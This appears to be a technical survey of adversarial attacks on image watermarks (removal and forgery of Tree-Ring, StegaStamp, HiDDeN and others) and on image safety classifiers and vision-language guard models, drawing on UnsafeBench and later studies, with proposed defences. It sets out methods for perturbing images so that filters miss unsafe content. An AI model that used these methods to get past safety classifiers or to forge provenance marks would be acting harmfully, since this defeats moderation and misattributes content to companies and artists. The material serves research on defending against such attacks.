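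The team also tested whether a provider could counter the attack by cleaning an image before looking for the mark. For Tree-Ring images attacked with a budget of 4/255, adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model raised the AUROC from 0.035 to 0.891. This treatment erases faint watermarks and can also erase an adversarial perturbation, but Tree-Ring's mark partly survives it. With a budget of 12/255, cleaning raised the AUROC only to 0.074. An attacker who expected the cleaning step could presumably include it in the attack, as Athalye's team did with defences of this kind.

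### Making a surrogate key

A surrogate classifier must learn to detect the watermark from examples. *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (Lukas, Diaa and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that the attacker knows the watermarking algorithm but not the provider's secret key or message. The attacker also has a public image generator that is worse than the provider's. In the experiments, the provider used Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the attacker used version 1.1.

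The attacker runs the published algorithm to create their own key, which gives them a working detector with gradients. They then perturb the provider's image so that the message this detector decodes is as far as possible from the one it decoded before. Like PGD, the search clips the perturbation to an ℓ∞ budget after each step, but it chooses each step by a different rule.

On Tree-Ring, a budget of 2/255 reduced the detection rate to 5.2%. Lukas and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate in WAVES. At the stricter WAVES threshold, the detector would have caught the same number of attacked images or fewer.

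The attack needed only one surrogate key, which Lukas and colleagues see as a flaw in the watermark's design. Changing a Tree-Ring key changes the pattern of rings but not the steps that recover the noise, so a perturbation that disrupts those steps works against any key.

The same attack was ineffective at budgets up to 10/255 against RivaGAN and WDM, two watermarks that use trained neural networks. Each WDM key requires training a new encoder and decoder, and two such pairs may hide their messages in different features. Lukas and colleagues removed those watermarks with another method, which trains a compression network to rebuild images without the message. They didn't test Stable Signature or StegaStamp.

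### A hundred surrogate decoders

If each trained decoder relies on slightly different features, an attacker can look for a perturbation that fools many decoders at once. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), from the same Duke group that had attacked HiDDeN and UDH directly, tried this with up to 100 surrogate models in *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*. In their threat model, the attacker can't query the detector and doesn't know its design, message length or training data.

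The attacker trains the surrogate encoders and decoders on other images. Each surrogate decoder Sᵢ then reads the marked picture, although it wasn't trained to read this particular mark, and the attacker flips every bit of its answer to get a target tᵢ. PGD looks for one perturbation that lowers the average loss over all m surrogates:

(1/m) × the sum over i of the squared error between Sᵢ(x + δ) and tᵢ

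The double-tail detector would still flag the image if the attack flipped every bit of the real decoder's output. The attack therefore stops as soon as enough of the surrogates' bits match their targets, before it flips too many of the real decoder's bits.

The attack had to optimise a single perturbation against all the surrogate decoders together. Computing a separate perturbation for each surrogate and taking their average or median didn't evade the detector, probably because combining them destroyed the patterns that made each one work.

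When half the surrogates were HiDDeN models and half were StegaStamp models, the attack evaded detection on more than 77% of images for each of five watermarks, including StegaStamp and Stable Signature. Two of the five had mathematical guarantees of robustness, but the attack's perturbations were larger than those guarantees cover.

Those perturbations were also much larger than the ones in WAVES. Hu and colleagues allowed pixel values to change by up to a quarter of their range, or about 64 levels out of 255, while WAVES allowed 8. Using 40 surrogates, their attack evaded detection every time against one HiDDeN model with a 30-bit message, and the largest change in each image averaged 23 levels. Attacking a larger network took 60 surrogates and an average largest change of 36 levels. Structural similarity between the images before and after the attack was still high. JPEG compression, blur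 and noise needed larger changes to succeed as often.

The table compares the three studies. They used different measures, so the numbers don't rank the attacks.

| Study | What the attacker needs | What the attack runs on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saberi and colleagues | Many marked and unmarked images | One classifier | Tree-Ring: AUROC 0.14 at 2/255; StegaStamp: 0.49 at 12/255 |
| Lukas and colleagues | The algorithm and a weaker generator | A detector with the attacker's own key | Tree-Ring: 5.2% detected at 2/255 |
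| Hu and colleagues | Other images and the computing power to train many watermark models | Up to 100 watermark decoders | StegaStamp and Stable Signature: more than 77% evasion, with changes up to 64/255 |

### StegaStamp in the NeurIPS 2024 contest

At the end of 2024, many of the researchers behind WAVES helped run *Erasing the Invisible*, a public contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Contestants had to remove watermarks from images while keeping image quality high. Each of the two tracks had 300 watermarked images. In the "black-box" track, contestants didn't know which watermarks the organisers had used. In the "beige-box" track, they knew the watermarking method used on each image but not its settings. Half of the beige-box images carried a modified StegaStamp watermark and half a variant of Tree-Ring.

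*A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top five teams in each track removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images on average. The team that won both tracks did better, with detection rates of 0.037 in the beige-box track (about 11 of the 300 images) and 0.043 in the black-box track (about 13 images) at a 0.1% false positive rate, according to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025).

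StegaStamp, the most robust of the three watermarks in WAVES, thus failed along with the others. The fifth-placed team had more success on the StegaStamp images. In *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm*, Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues (2025) report that the detector found no watermark in any of the 150 images after their attack. The team reported this result itself, but used the contest's measure.

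Neither team got these results from the PGD attacks in WAVES. The winners had tried attacking several image encoders at once, following the WAVES method, but found that this didn't meaningfully disrupt the marks. For StegaStamp, both teams designed their attacks around how the scheme works.

The winners also changed the StegaStamp images more than the PGD budgets in WAVES allow. The attacked images had an average PSNR of 28 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 10 levels out of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits the change in each pixel value to 8 levels, which keeps the PSNR at about 30 decibels or higher.

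### What StegaStamp's perfect scores had measured

StegaStamp scored 1.000 against all eight PGD attacks in WAVES because none of the perturbations transferred to its decoder. PGD succeeded in moving an embedding or fooling a ResNet-18, but if the StegaStamp decoder relies on other features, the resulting perturbations may affect it little more than random noise would. We can therefore infer little from the perfect scores about how small a perturbation optimized against the decoder itself would have to be.

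The same mistake had led researchers to trust many of the defences that Athalye's and Tramèr's teams later broke. Earlier attacks on those defences had failed because of misleading gradients or the wrong loss, whereas the WAVES attacks took their gradients from the wrong model. An and colleagues acknowledged that their attackers knew very little and that better-informed ones might be more effective, but suggested that StegaStamp's robustness could guide the design of future watermarks.

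A larger budget alone doesn't explain why later attacks succeeded. Hu and colleagues also ran the WAVES embedding attack on ResNet-18 against HiDDeN, with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range, and it almost never evaded detection. Their own attack succeeded far more often at a much smaller budget of 0.1. The main difference was that it used watermark decoders as surrogates.

The WAVES result may still be roughly right for attacks that change the image by at most 8/255 and have no access to the decoder. No other team showed that it could reliably remove StegaStamp marks under those limits. Saberi's team came closest, with an AUROC of 0.923 at 8/255. But a real attacker could make larger changes.

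Hu and colleagues don't know how well their attack would work on an unfamiliar watermark, so they suggest that a provider could protect itself by inventing a very different one and keeping the method confidential. The contest's black-box track gives some reason to doubt this, because the winners removed almost as many marks there as in the track where they knew the methods. However, they could submit images up to five times a day and see their scores, so they had some feedback from the detector. A provider that keeps its detector private doesn't have to give attackers this feedback.

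## Forged watermarks and designs that resist optimised changes

Neural watermarks such as HiDDeN have little protection once their decoder leaks. Older designs assumed that attackers would know the algorithm, so they relied on a secret key. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Enoal Gesny and Eva Giboulot) compares two neural watermarks, Video Seal and TrustMark, with Broken-Arrows, a keyed design from 2008.

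### How Broken-Arrows reads its mark

The Broken-Arrows detector first computes the image's wavelet coefficients, which describe its detail at several scales. It combines 60,492 of them into a vector r of 128 numbers, using secret directions that depend on the key. It then measures the angle θ between r and a secret vector k of length 1:

cos θ = |r · k| / ‖r‖

The image counts as marked if the angle is small enough. For an unmarked image, r points in an effectively random direction, and in 128 dimensions two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. To mark an image, the embedder picks the nearest of 50 secret vectors and shifts the coefficients so that r moves towards it. The formula gives the same result for r and −r, so an attacker can't hide the mark by reversing r, just as flipping every bit doesn't evade a double-tail detector.

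Gesny and Giboulot applied the same rule to the neural marks. For r, they used the decoder's outputs before rounding (256 numbers for Video Seal and 100 for TrustMark). They built k from the message by replacing each 0 with −1 and scaling to length 1. With 256 outputs, an unmarked image has about a one-in-a-million chance of an angle below 73° between r and k.

The test used 200 photographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Every mark had the same strength, a PSNR of 42 decibels, and every detector had a false alarm rate of one in a million.

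### Erasing the marks with full knowledge

For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared change, so a drop of 20 decibels means the typical change is ten times as large.

Gesny and Giboulot attacked the neural watermarks with DDN, a close relative of PGD. After each gradient step, DDN projects the change onto a sphere around the image. It shrinks the sphere when the attack succeeds and enlarges it when the attack fails, to look for the smallest change that works. For Broken-Arrows, they gave the attacker the key and used a formula to compute the best possible change exactly.

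| Change to the image | PSNR | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Adding any of the watermarks | 42 dB | 2.0 levels out of 255 |
| Erasing Video Seal's mark | about 60 dB | 0.26 levels |
| Erasing the Broken-Arrows mark | about 40 dB | 2.6 levels |

Erasing Video Seal's mark took a change about one eighth the size of the mark, while erasing the Broken-Arrows mark in every image took a change larger than the mark. TrustMark was also clearly easier to erase than Broken-Arrows. A better attack on the neural marks could only widen the gap, because the Broken-Arrows figure is already the smallest change that erases the mark.

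The change that erases Video Seal's mark is slightly smaller than the error from rounding pixel values to whole levels, typically 0.29 levels. An attacker who saves the result as an 8-bit file may therefore need a somewhat larger change. The attacks also stop as soon as an image falls below the one-in-a-million threshold, so a provider who accepts more false alarms could still detect some of these images.

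Gesny and Giboulot attribute the gap to "blind spots" in the neural detectors. Because a network learns from a finite set of images, it wrongly reports no mark at many points close to a marked image, and an attacker can find these points by following the gradient. In their view, Broken-Arrows has no such spots because of the way it detects its mark.

They also point out that neural detectors have no secret key, so anyone who obtains the detector can erase or copy the mark. But secrecy can't explain the 40 decibels, because the attacker in that test had the key to Broken Arrows, the older design, which still resisted small changes.

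### Where the neural marks did better

Gesny and Giboulot also tested an attacker who sees only a detector's yes-or-no answers and can query it up to 2,000 times per image. To erase every Broken-Arrows mark, this attacker had to make changes more than five times as large as for the neural marks, resulting in a PSNR nearly 15 decibels lower.

The result surprised the researchers, because the attack works best on detectors with a nearly flat decision boundary, and Broken-Arrows has one. The difference arose early in the search, which begins by finding an altered image that the detector rejects and then moves it closer to the original. The first such image was much further from the original for Broken-Arrows than for Video Seal, and a poor start slows the rest of the search. The researchers suspect that the geometry of neural detectors makes good starting points easier to find, but did not test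 this.

Broken-Arrows was the most secure of the three against attacks that used another model or measure in place of the detector's answers, as long as the PSNR stayed at 35 decibels or above (a typical pixel change of up to 4.5 levels). Video Seal did better when attackers accepted more visible damage than that. One of these attacks rebuilds patches of the image with a generator's encoder and decoder, which discards the medium-fine detail that carries much of the Broken-Arrows mark.

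Video Seal was also slightly more robust to compression and regeneration attacks that used no feedback, although erasing any of the three marks with these attacks reduced the PSNR to 30 decibels or less. TrustMark did worst overall and failed under very strong JPEG compression.

The comparison tested only whether a mark could be detected. Video Seal and TrustMark can also carry a message, and their designers trained them to withstand cropping and rotation, but the comparison covered neither ability. Broken-Arrows is therefore a good argument for keyed detection, but not yet a replacement for a watermark that has to identify a user from a cropped picture.

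### How an attacker forges a mark

Forgery makes a detector report a mark that nobody embedded. The attacker starts with an unmarked image x, chooses the provider's message w as the target, and uses PGD to

minimise L(F(x + δ), w) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where F is the watermark decoder. This is the same optimisation as removal with a different target. Removal works without knowing the message, whereas forgery requires it, but an attacker who has the decoder and one marked image can usually read the message from that image.

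*MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways to forge a watermark, neither of which needs gradients. An attacker who knows the whole system, such as a dishonest partner running the detector, can extract the watermark from one image and embed it in another. An attacker with pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked images can average the differences between them and add the result to a new image. Averaging works best when the watermark hardly depends on the image, because the shared pattern then remains while everything else cancels out.

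A forged mark does more harm to attribution than a removed one. Removing a mark makes an image untraceable, but Zhou and colleagues argue that this does little harm to the company or artist behind it. A forged mark can make a company appear responsible for an illegal picture that its model never produced, or pass off a fake as an artist's work. Cao and colleagues add that a false record of origin can make misinformation more credible. Removal matters more to a social network that uses marks to find AI-generated fakes, since it lets a fake go undetected.

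Making a watermark harder to remove can also make it easier to forge. A detector that tolerates more changes to a marked image accepts a larger set of images, which can give a forger more targets.

### Forging and removing marks in a generator's starting noise

The WAVES team failed to forge a Tree-Ring mark by attacking a surrogate classifier, but Müller and colleagues succeeded in 2025 with a better surrogate, a public diffusion model. An attacker can use this model to estimate a picture's starting noise, much as Tree-Ring's detector does. To forge the mark, the attacker uses gradient descent to alter an unmarked picture until its estimated starting noise matches that of a marked one. To remove the mark, the attacker uses the same method to push a marked picture's estimated noise towards the opposite of its original value. Both attacks require only one marked picture and can be done without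 the key.

Duong, Lei and Lau (2026), in *PGID*, tested these attacks on Tree-Ring and three related watermarks, using 100 images of each kind. They also proposed a defence, progressive guided inversion and denoising (PGID), which tries to restore the image's latent representation before the detector looks for the mark. It works as follows:

1. Run the diffusion model backwards from the suspect image and record every intermediate latent representation.
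2. Go back to the start and take a few backward steps, pushing the representation away from the recorded ones.
3. Denoise for more steps than the backward run took.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 over progressively longer stretches.
5. Run the model all the way backwards and read the mark as usual.

The extra denoising removes some of the attacker's perturbation as if it were noise. The table gives detection rates after 150 attack steps, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the provider's model and version 1.5 as the attacker's. The forgeries started from ordinary photographs. The false positive rate was 1% for Tree-Ring and one in a million for the others.

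| Watermark | Removal attack | Removal attack, with PGID | Forgery | Forgery, with PGID | Genuine mark, with PGID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 10% | 100% | 100% | 9% | 96% |
| Gaussian Shading | 0% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| PRC | 0% | 98% | 100% | 3% | 93% |
| T2SMark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

Without PGID, every forgery succeeded. T2SMark still detected its watermark after the removal attack but could no longer recover the message, because only about half the bits matched.

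The removal results make Gaussian Shading look weaker than it is. After 150 steps, its average bitwise accuracy was 0.01, so the attack had flipped nearly all 256 bits. After 50 steps, it was 0.29, or about 74 matching bits, and an unmarked image would score that low less than once in a billion times. A double-tail detector would therefore have caught most of these images without PGID. An attacker who expected such a detector could aim for a random noise pattern instead of the opposite one.

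PGID makes detection slower. With the settings Duong and colleagues used, checking for a removed mark takes about 200 diffusion steps instead of 50, and checking for a forgery takes about 300. The two checks use different settings, so the provider has to decide which attack to suspect. The provider checks for removal if the ordinary detector finds no mark, and for forgery if it finds one on a suspicious picture.

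The defence was weaker with PixArt-α, a generator of a different design that needed its own settings. In a test with 30 images of each kind, the detector still accepted 27% of Gaussian Shading forgeries and 23% of Tree-Ring forgeries after 150 attack steps.

These tests used attacks designed against the ordinary detector, not against PGID. An attacker could try BPDA, which broke several other defences that clean an image first. Until someone does, PGID's high recovery rates apply only to attackers who don't know that the provider uses it.

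### Giving each picture its own pattern

Müller's forgery works partly because Tree-Ring puts the same rings in the same place in every picture. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, by Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), proposes ISTS, a design that addresses removal and forgery together. ISTS varies the mark from picture to picture and changes the detection rule, rather than training the watermark on attacked images.

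The generator first makes an unmarked picture from the user's prompt. CLIP converts this picture into an embedding, and a classifier uses the embedding to choose where to put the watermark and at which denoising step to add it. The generator then makes the picture again with the watermark. The detector computes the suspect picture's embedding, which should lead to the same choices, and looks for the watermark in the chosen place. A watermark copied from a picture of a dog to a picture of a street will probably be in the wrong place.

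The detector also compares the estimated noise with both the pattern and its negative, and uses the closer match. For Tree-Ring-style marks, this works as a double-tail detector, so it catches an attacker who pushes the noise to the opposite extreme.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight watermarks against three removal attacks and three forgery attacks. The table shows the AUROC for four of the designs under the hardest attack of each type. A high score is better for removal, and a low score is better for forgery because it means forged images look like unmarked ones.

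| Watermark | Removal, worst case | Forgery, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 0.267 | 0.991 |
| Gaussian Shading | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Shallow Diffuse | 0.675 | 0.953 |
| ISTS | 0.821 | 0.949 |

ISTS had the best score in both columns, but a provider could hardly rely on it. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only 18% of marked images after the hardest removal attack and accepted 37% of images after the hardest forgery attack. Zhu and colleagues call its worst-case robustness unsatisfactory. It did much better against Müller's forgery alone, accepting none of the forged images at that threshold.

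The comparison on removal also favours ISTS, because it used a two-sided rule while the other designs used one-sided rules. An AUROC of zero means every attacked image scored below every unmarked one, so a two-sided rule would separate the two groups perfectly. When Zhu and colleagues gave ISTS a one-sided rule, its AUROC fell to 0.713, only slightly above that of Shallow Diffuse. Choosing a different place for each picture helped more against forgery. Without it, the AUROC for Müller's attack rose from 0.634 to 0.720.

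None of the attacks was adaptive. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know how the watermark works, yet they have published its code. An attacker with a similar classifier could estimate where the pattern belongs in a given picture and attack that place. The design also slows generation, because the generator has to make each picture once without the mark before it can add the mark.

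### A guaranteed radius from random noise

A proof of robustness covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, provided one for both removal and forgery. Most of them belong to the Duke group that had attacked HiDDeN directly, and they used HiDDeN as the watermark to protect. Their method, randomised smoothing, changes only how the detector reads an image:

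1. Make many copies of the image and add different Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Decode every copy and compute its bitwise accuracy.
3. Compare the median accuracy with the detection threshold.

If an attacker changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of less than R, every noisy copy shifts by the same distance. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, this shift can raise the probability of any event from Φ(a) to at most Φ(a + R/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

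If noisy copies of the original image fall below an accuracy y with probability at most Φ(−R/σ), then noisy copies of the attacked image fall below y with probability at most Φ(0), which is one half. Their median accuracy therefore can't fall below y, whatever method the attacker used.

The invented example below assumes a 30-bit message, σ = 0.1, and a decoder that reads each bit correctly in 90% of noisy copies, with independent errors. Without an attack, the median number of matching bits is 27.

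| Radius R | Share of copies allowed below the guaranteed accuracy, Φ(−R/σ) | Guaranteed matching bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30.9% | 26 |
| 0.10 | 15.9% | 25 |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 0.30 | 0.13% | 21 |

If the detector requires 26 matching bits, this image is safe from every removal attack up to a radius of about 0.09, but the proof does not cover larger changes. The same argument limits how high the median can rise on an unmarked image under a forgery attack.

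Jiang and colleagues also tried taking a majority vote on each bit separately, but this gave weaker guarantees. They attribute this to correlations between errors in different bits, which the median of the overall accuracy accounts for.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same percentile, but too much noise stops the decoder from recovering the message. The team therefore trained HiDDeN with Gaussian noise between the encoder and decoder, which greatly improved the guarantee against removal.

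The guarantee covers only small changes. The team used σ = 0.1 and 10,000 noisy copies, and accepted a 0.1% chance that the estimated bound was wrong. At those settings, the largest radius the method can prove is about 0.32, even for a decoder that never makes a mistake, because testing 10,000 copies can't rule out rare failures. In the 128-by-128-pixel colour images they used, a change of that length averages less than 0.4 levels per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. Rotating or cropping an image usually changes it far more.

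Decoding 10,000 copies of every image also takes a lot of computation for anyone who has to check millions of uploads. The team used only 100 copies when testing actual attacks.

In one of those attacks, which was adaptive, the attacker made 100 noisy copies of the image at each step, found the one with the median accuracy and followed its gradient. Under larger perturbations, the smoothed decoder made fewer errors than ordinary HiDDeN against both removal and forgery. An attack that averaged the gradient over many copies, as in EOT, might do better outside the guaranteed radius, but the guarantee would still hold inside it.

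### Signing the content of the picture

MetaSeal uses a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the private key can create. The signature covers a description of the picture, so a forger can't simply reuse it on an unrelated one. The system works as follows:

1. A captioning model writes a short description of the picture.
2. The provider signs the description with the private key, which produces a 512-bit signature.
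3. The system stores the description and signature in a QR code, a square pattern of black and white cells.
4. A neural network hides the QR code in the picture.
5. To check a picture, a verifier runs the network in reverse, reads the QR code and tests the signature with the public key.

A signature is useless if even one of its 512 bits is wrong. If each bit had a 1% chance of error, all 512 would be correct only 0.6% of the time. When HiDDeN was trained with 512-bit messages, its accuracy stayed close to one half. MetaSeal hides a QR code of 2,809 cells in a picture, and it recovered every cell in unaltered pictures. QR codes also have built-in error correction, which repairs a limited number of damaged cells.

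This larger payload makes the mark more visible. The average PSNR on one collection of photographs was 34.4 decibels, a typical change of nearly 5 levels, compared with 37.4 decibels for HiDDeN. The mark is also fragile. Verification became unreliable at JPEG quality settings of about 84 or lower, and cropping away a quarter of the picture reduced the success rate to 83%. Regenerating a picture with a diffusion model destroyed the signature. Zhou and colleagues accept this fragility because they designed MetaSeal to prevent forgery and want substantial edits to invalidate the signature.

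In two tests of adaptive forgery, the attacker took a valid QR code from one picture and tried to hide it in another with similar content. The attacker first blended the code faintly into the new picture, then in the second test trained a copy of the hiding network on the original training data. The real network failed to recover a readable code in either case.

Zhou and colleagues argue that PGD would fail too, because an attacker without the private key can't create a valid signature. That is true for a new description, but an attacker with the network's weights could copy an existing signature by using PGD to adjust an unmarked picture until the reverse network outputs the QR code from a genuine picture. The signature in that code is valid, so only comparing the signed description with the new picture could expose the forgery. MetaSeal treats that comparison as a supplementary check, and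 a short description such as "a man in a suit" would fit many pictures.

The team didn't run this attack, and their threat model assumes the attacker lacks the weights. That assumption conflicts with their aim of letting anyone verify a picture, since a verifier needs either the network or access to a service that runs it. If the provider publishes the network, the security of the signature depends on how precisely the description identifies the picture. A longer description would help, but it requires a denser QR code, which in the team's tests was less likely to survive ordinary changes to the picture.

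## Testing image safety classifiers: the UnsafeBench study

A safety classifier has to judge an image by its content, without the secret key or provider-embedded message that a watermark detector can rely on. Many safety classifiers are free to download, so an attacker can compute their gradients. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared eight classifiers on photographs and AI-generated images, then tested the seven with public weights against random noise and three gradient attacks, including PGD.

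### The images and the classifiers

The team took its 11 categories of unsafe content from OpenAI's policy for the DALL·E image generator: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. They turned these into 158 search terms and collected images from LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion captioned web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures mostly made with Stable Diffusion.

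Three of the researchers labelled the images. After they dropped the unclear ones, 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images remained, split almost evenly between the two sources. The labellers' agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) relabelled part of the test set under its own policies, and far fewer images counted as unsafe. A classifier's score on UnsafeBench therefore depends partly on which policy defines "unsafe".

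Five of the eight classifiers are conventional ones, which turn an image directly into a score. Four of these start from CLIP's embedding of the image. Q16 compares this embedding with two learned text embeddings, one for acceptable and one for objectionable content. MultiHeaded and NSFW_Detector add small trained layers, and SD_Filter, which comes with Stable Diffusion, measures how close the embedding is to 20 sensitive concepts. Instead of CLIP, the fifth classifier, NudeNet, uses a smaller network trained on about 160,000 images.

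The other three, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V, are vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and answer in text. Qu's team asked each model to classify the images as safe or unsafe. The answers were sometimes long sentences, so the team trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to sort them into safe, unsafe and uncertain.

Without an attack, GPT-4V had the highest overall F1 score, 0.71, compared with 0.56 for InstructBLIP and 0.55 for LLaVA. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags). The classifiers averaged F1 scores of nearly 0.8 on sexual and shocking images but below 0.5 on hate, harassment and self-harm.

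### Missed images and false alarms

When a filter misses an unsafe image, the image reaches the people the filter should protect. When it wrongly flags a safe one, it blocks a legitimate user and may lead to an undeserved penalty. In the hateful category, Q16 missed 31% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 17% of safe ones, while GPT-4V missed only 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. Q16 had the higher F1 score in this category, but an operator who cares most about missed images would prefer GPT-4V.

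The threshold sets the balance between the two errors. *ShieldGemma 2* describes a filter that answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether an image breaks a policy. Leaving out two adjustment constants, its score is

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word. The invented scores below show how the operator's choice of threshold matters under attack.

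| Image | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.90 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Unsafe, perturbed to look safe | 0.45 | Blocked | Missed | Missed |
| Harmless | 0.10 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Harmless, perturbed to look unsafe | 0.55 | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Allowed |

A lower threshold protects against the first attack but makes the second easier. This protection is limited against a white-box attacker, because PGD can keep lowering the score until it falls below the new threshold or the perturbation budget runs out.

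Average error rates may not reveal an attack. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, 1% of them unsafe, and its filter catches 90% of the unsafe images. The filter misses 1,000 unsafe images a day. If someone perturbs 100 of the unsafe images and all 100 get through, the total rises to about 1,090, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. The operator therefore needs a separate test on perturbed images.

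UnsafeBench attacks both safe and unsafe images but reports one robust accuracy for the two together, so an operator can't tell whether missed unsafe images or false alarms are the larger risk. Suppose a sample contains 300 safe and 200 unsafe images, and the attack changes 150 decisions. Robust accuracy is 0.70 whether the attack got 150 unsafe images past the classifier or caused 150 false alarms.

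The measure also leaves out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. If a filter classifies 80% of images correctly and keeps 70% of those decisions under attack, it still classifies only 56% of all images correctly.

### Which output the attacker changes

For a conventional classifier, PGD raises the cross-entropy loss for the correct label, safe or unsafe, as it does on any image classifier.

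Qu and colleagues used targeted attacks on vision-language models because these models can give many answers besides "safe" and "unsafe", so raising the loss for "the image is safe" might produce an unrelated answer. The target was text giving the opposite answer, such as "unsafe", and the loss measured how unlikely the model was to write it. The attack stopped once RoBERTa sorted the model's answer into the opposite class.

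The attacker can differentiate this loss but not the final decision, because the vision-language model passes text to RoBERTa. Text is discrete, so no useful gradient flows back through it. PGD can make the target text more likely for many steps without changing the model's output.

### Results with a budget of 0.01

All four perturbations had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. FGSM took one step, while PGD and DeepFool took up to 100. DeepFool, like FAB in AutoAttack, looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary. The team drew three samples of 500 correctly classified images for each classifier. The table gives the average robust accuracy, first for LAION-5B and then for Lexica.

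| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.497 / 0.313 | 0.002 / 0.001 | 0.170 / 0.115 | 0.417 / 0.357 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.707 / 0.474 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.321 / 0.157 | 0.507 / 0.408 |
| SD_Filter | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.353 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.047 / 0.069 | 0.413 / 0.355 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.451 | 0.001 / 0.000 | 0.423 / 0.325 | 0.507 / 0.444 |
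| NudeNet | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.105 / 0.076 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.092 / 0.082 | 0.299 / 0.290 |
| LLaVA | 0.945 / 0.959 | 0.784 / 0.648 | 0.712 / 0.587 | 0.458 / 0.469 | 0.725 / 0.666 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 / 0.999 | 0.621 / 0.648 | 0.472 / 0.565 | 0.163 / 0.324 | 0.563 / 0.634 |

Qu and colleagues summarize the robustness of the conventional classifiers with the averages in the last column, which range from 0.299 to 0.507 on LAION-5B and from 0.290 to 0.444 on Lexica. These averages make the classifiers look much more robust than they are, because random noise, which changed almost no decisions, accounts for a quarter of each one. An attacker would use the most effective attack, and PGD left at most 3 correct decisions in 1,000.

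The averages also support two of the team's conclusions less well than they seem to: that NudeNet is the most fragile classifier because it doesn't build on a large pretrained model, and that AI-generated images are easier to perturb than real ones. Both differences show up mainly under FGSM and DeepFool. Under PGD, every conventional classifier scores close to zero on both kinds of image. A smaller perturbation budget might show which classifiers are harder to fool, but at 0.01 a competent white-box attacker would see no practical difference.

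Operators have to consider simple image transformations as well as small perturbations. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, found that such transformations, made without gradients, could change the decisions of commercial moderation services.

### Are vision-language classifiers sturdier?

LLaVA and InstructBLIP kept about 50% to 70% of their correct decisions under PGD, which UnsafeBench treats as a sign that vision-language classifiers are more resilient. But several of the results suggest that PGD worked poorly on these two models.

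DeepFool fooled both LLaVA and InstructBLIP on more images than PGD did, for both image sources, although the two attacks had the same budget and number of steps. On the conventional classifiers, PGD succeeded on more images in every case. DeepFool's results alone lower the upper bound on robust accuracy from 0.712 to 0.458 for LLaVA on LAION-5B, and from 0.472 to 0.163 for InstructBLIP. Counting an image as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeded could lower both figures further.

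PGD's extra steps also added little against LLaVA. Going from one FGSM step to 100 PGD steps lowered LLaVA's robust accuracy by 6 or 7 points, but took every conventional classifier almost to zero. Random noise alone changed about 5% of LLaVA's decisions, so some of them were evidently unstable, and it is odd that an attack designed to change them did so little.

These are symptoms of gradient masking or a badly chosen loss, though the results don't show which. A vanishing cross-entropy gradient is an unlikely cause, because these attacks lowered the loss for a target text, and that loss's gradient with respect to the model's scores is largest when the target is unlikely. A poor step size or a mismatch between the target text and the answer given to RoBERTa could also explain the results.

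The results for the team's own classifier, PerspectiveVision, raise the same doubt. PerspectiveVision is a version of LLaVA fine-tuned on 80% of the UnsafeBench images, with no adversarial examples in its training. Under PGD, it kept 92.6% of its correct decisions on the remaining images and 88.6% on another dataset. Fine-tuning may have moved the images further from the decision boundary, but ordinary training rarely produces this much robustness, so the result needs a stronger test.

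Other studies show that attackers can get useful gradients from models that generate text. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023) reports successful attacks on image captioning and question answering. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) finds that the gradient through the image encoder alone is enough to change a model's text output.

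The closest evidence comes from *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked four guard models. These are vision-language models fine-tuned to screen what users send to an AI system or what it replies. One of the attacks lowers the loss for the output "unsafe", much as the attack by Qu's team did. With a budget of 8/255, it made the guards flag 76% to 95% of harmless images when the attacker knew the accompanying text.

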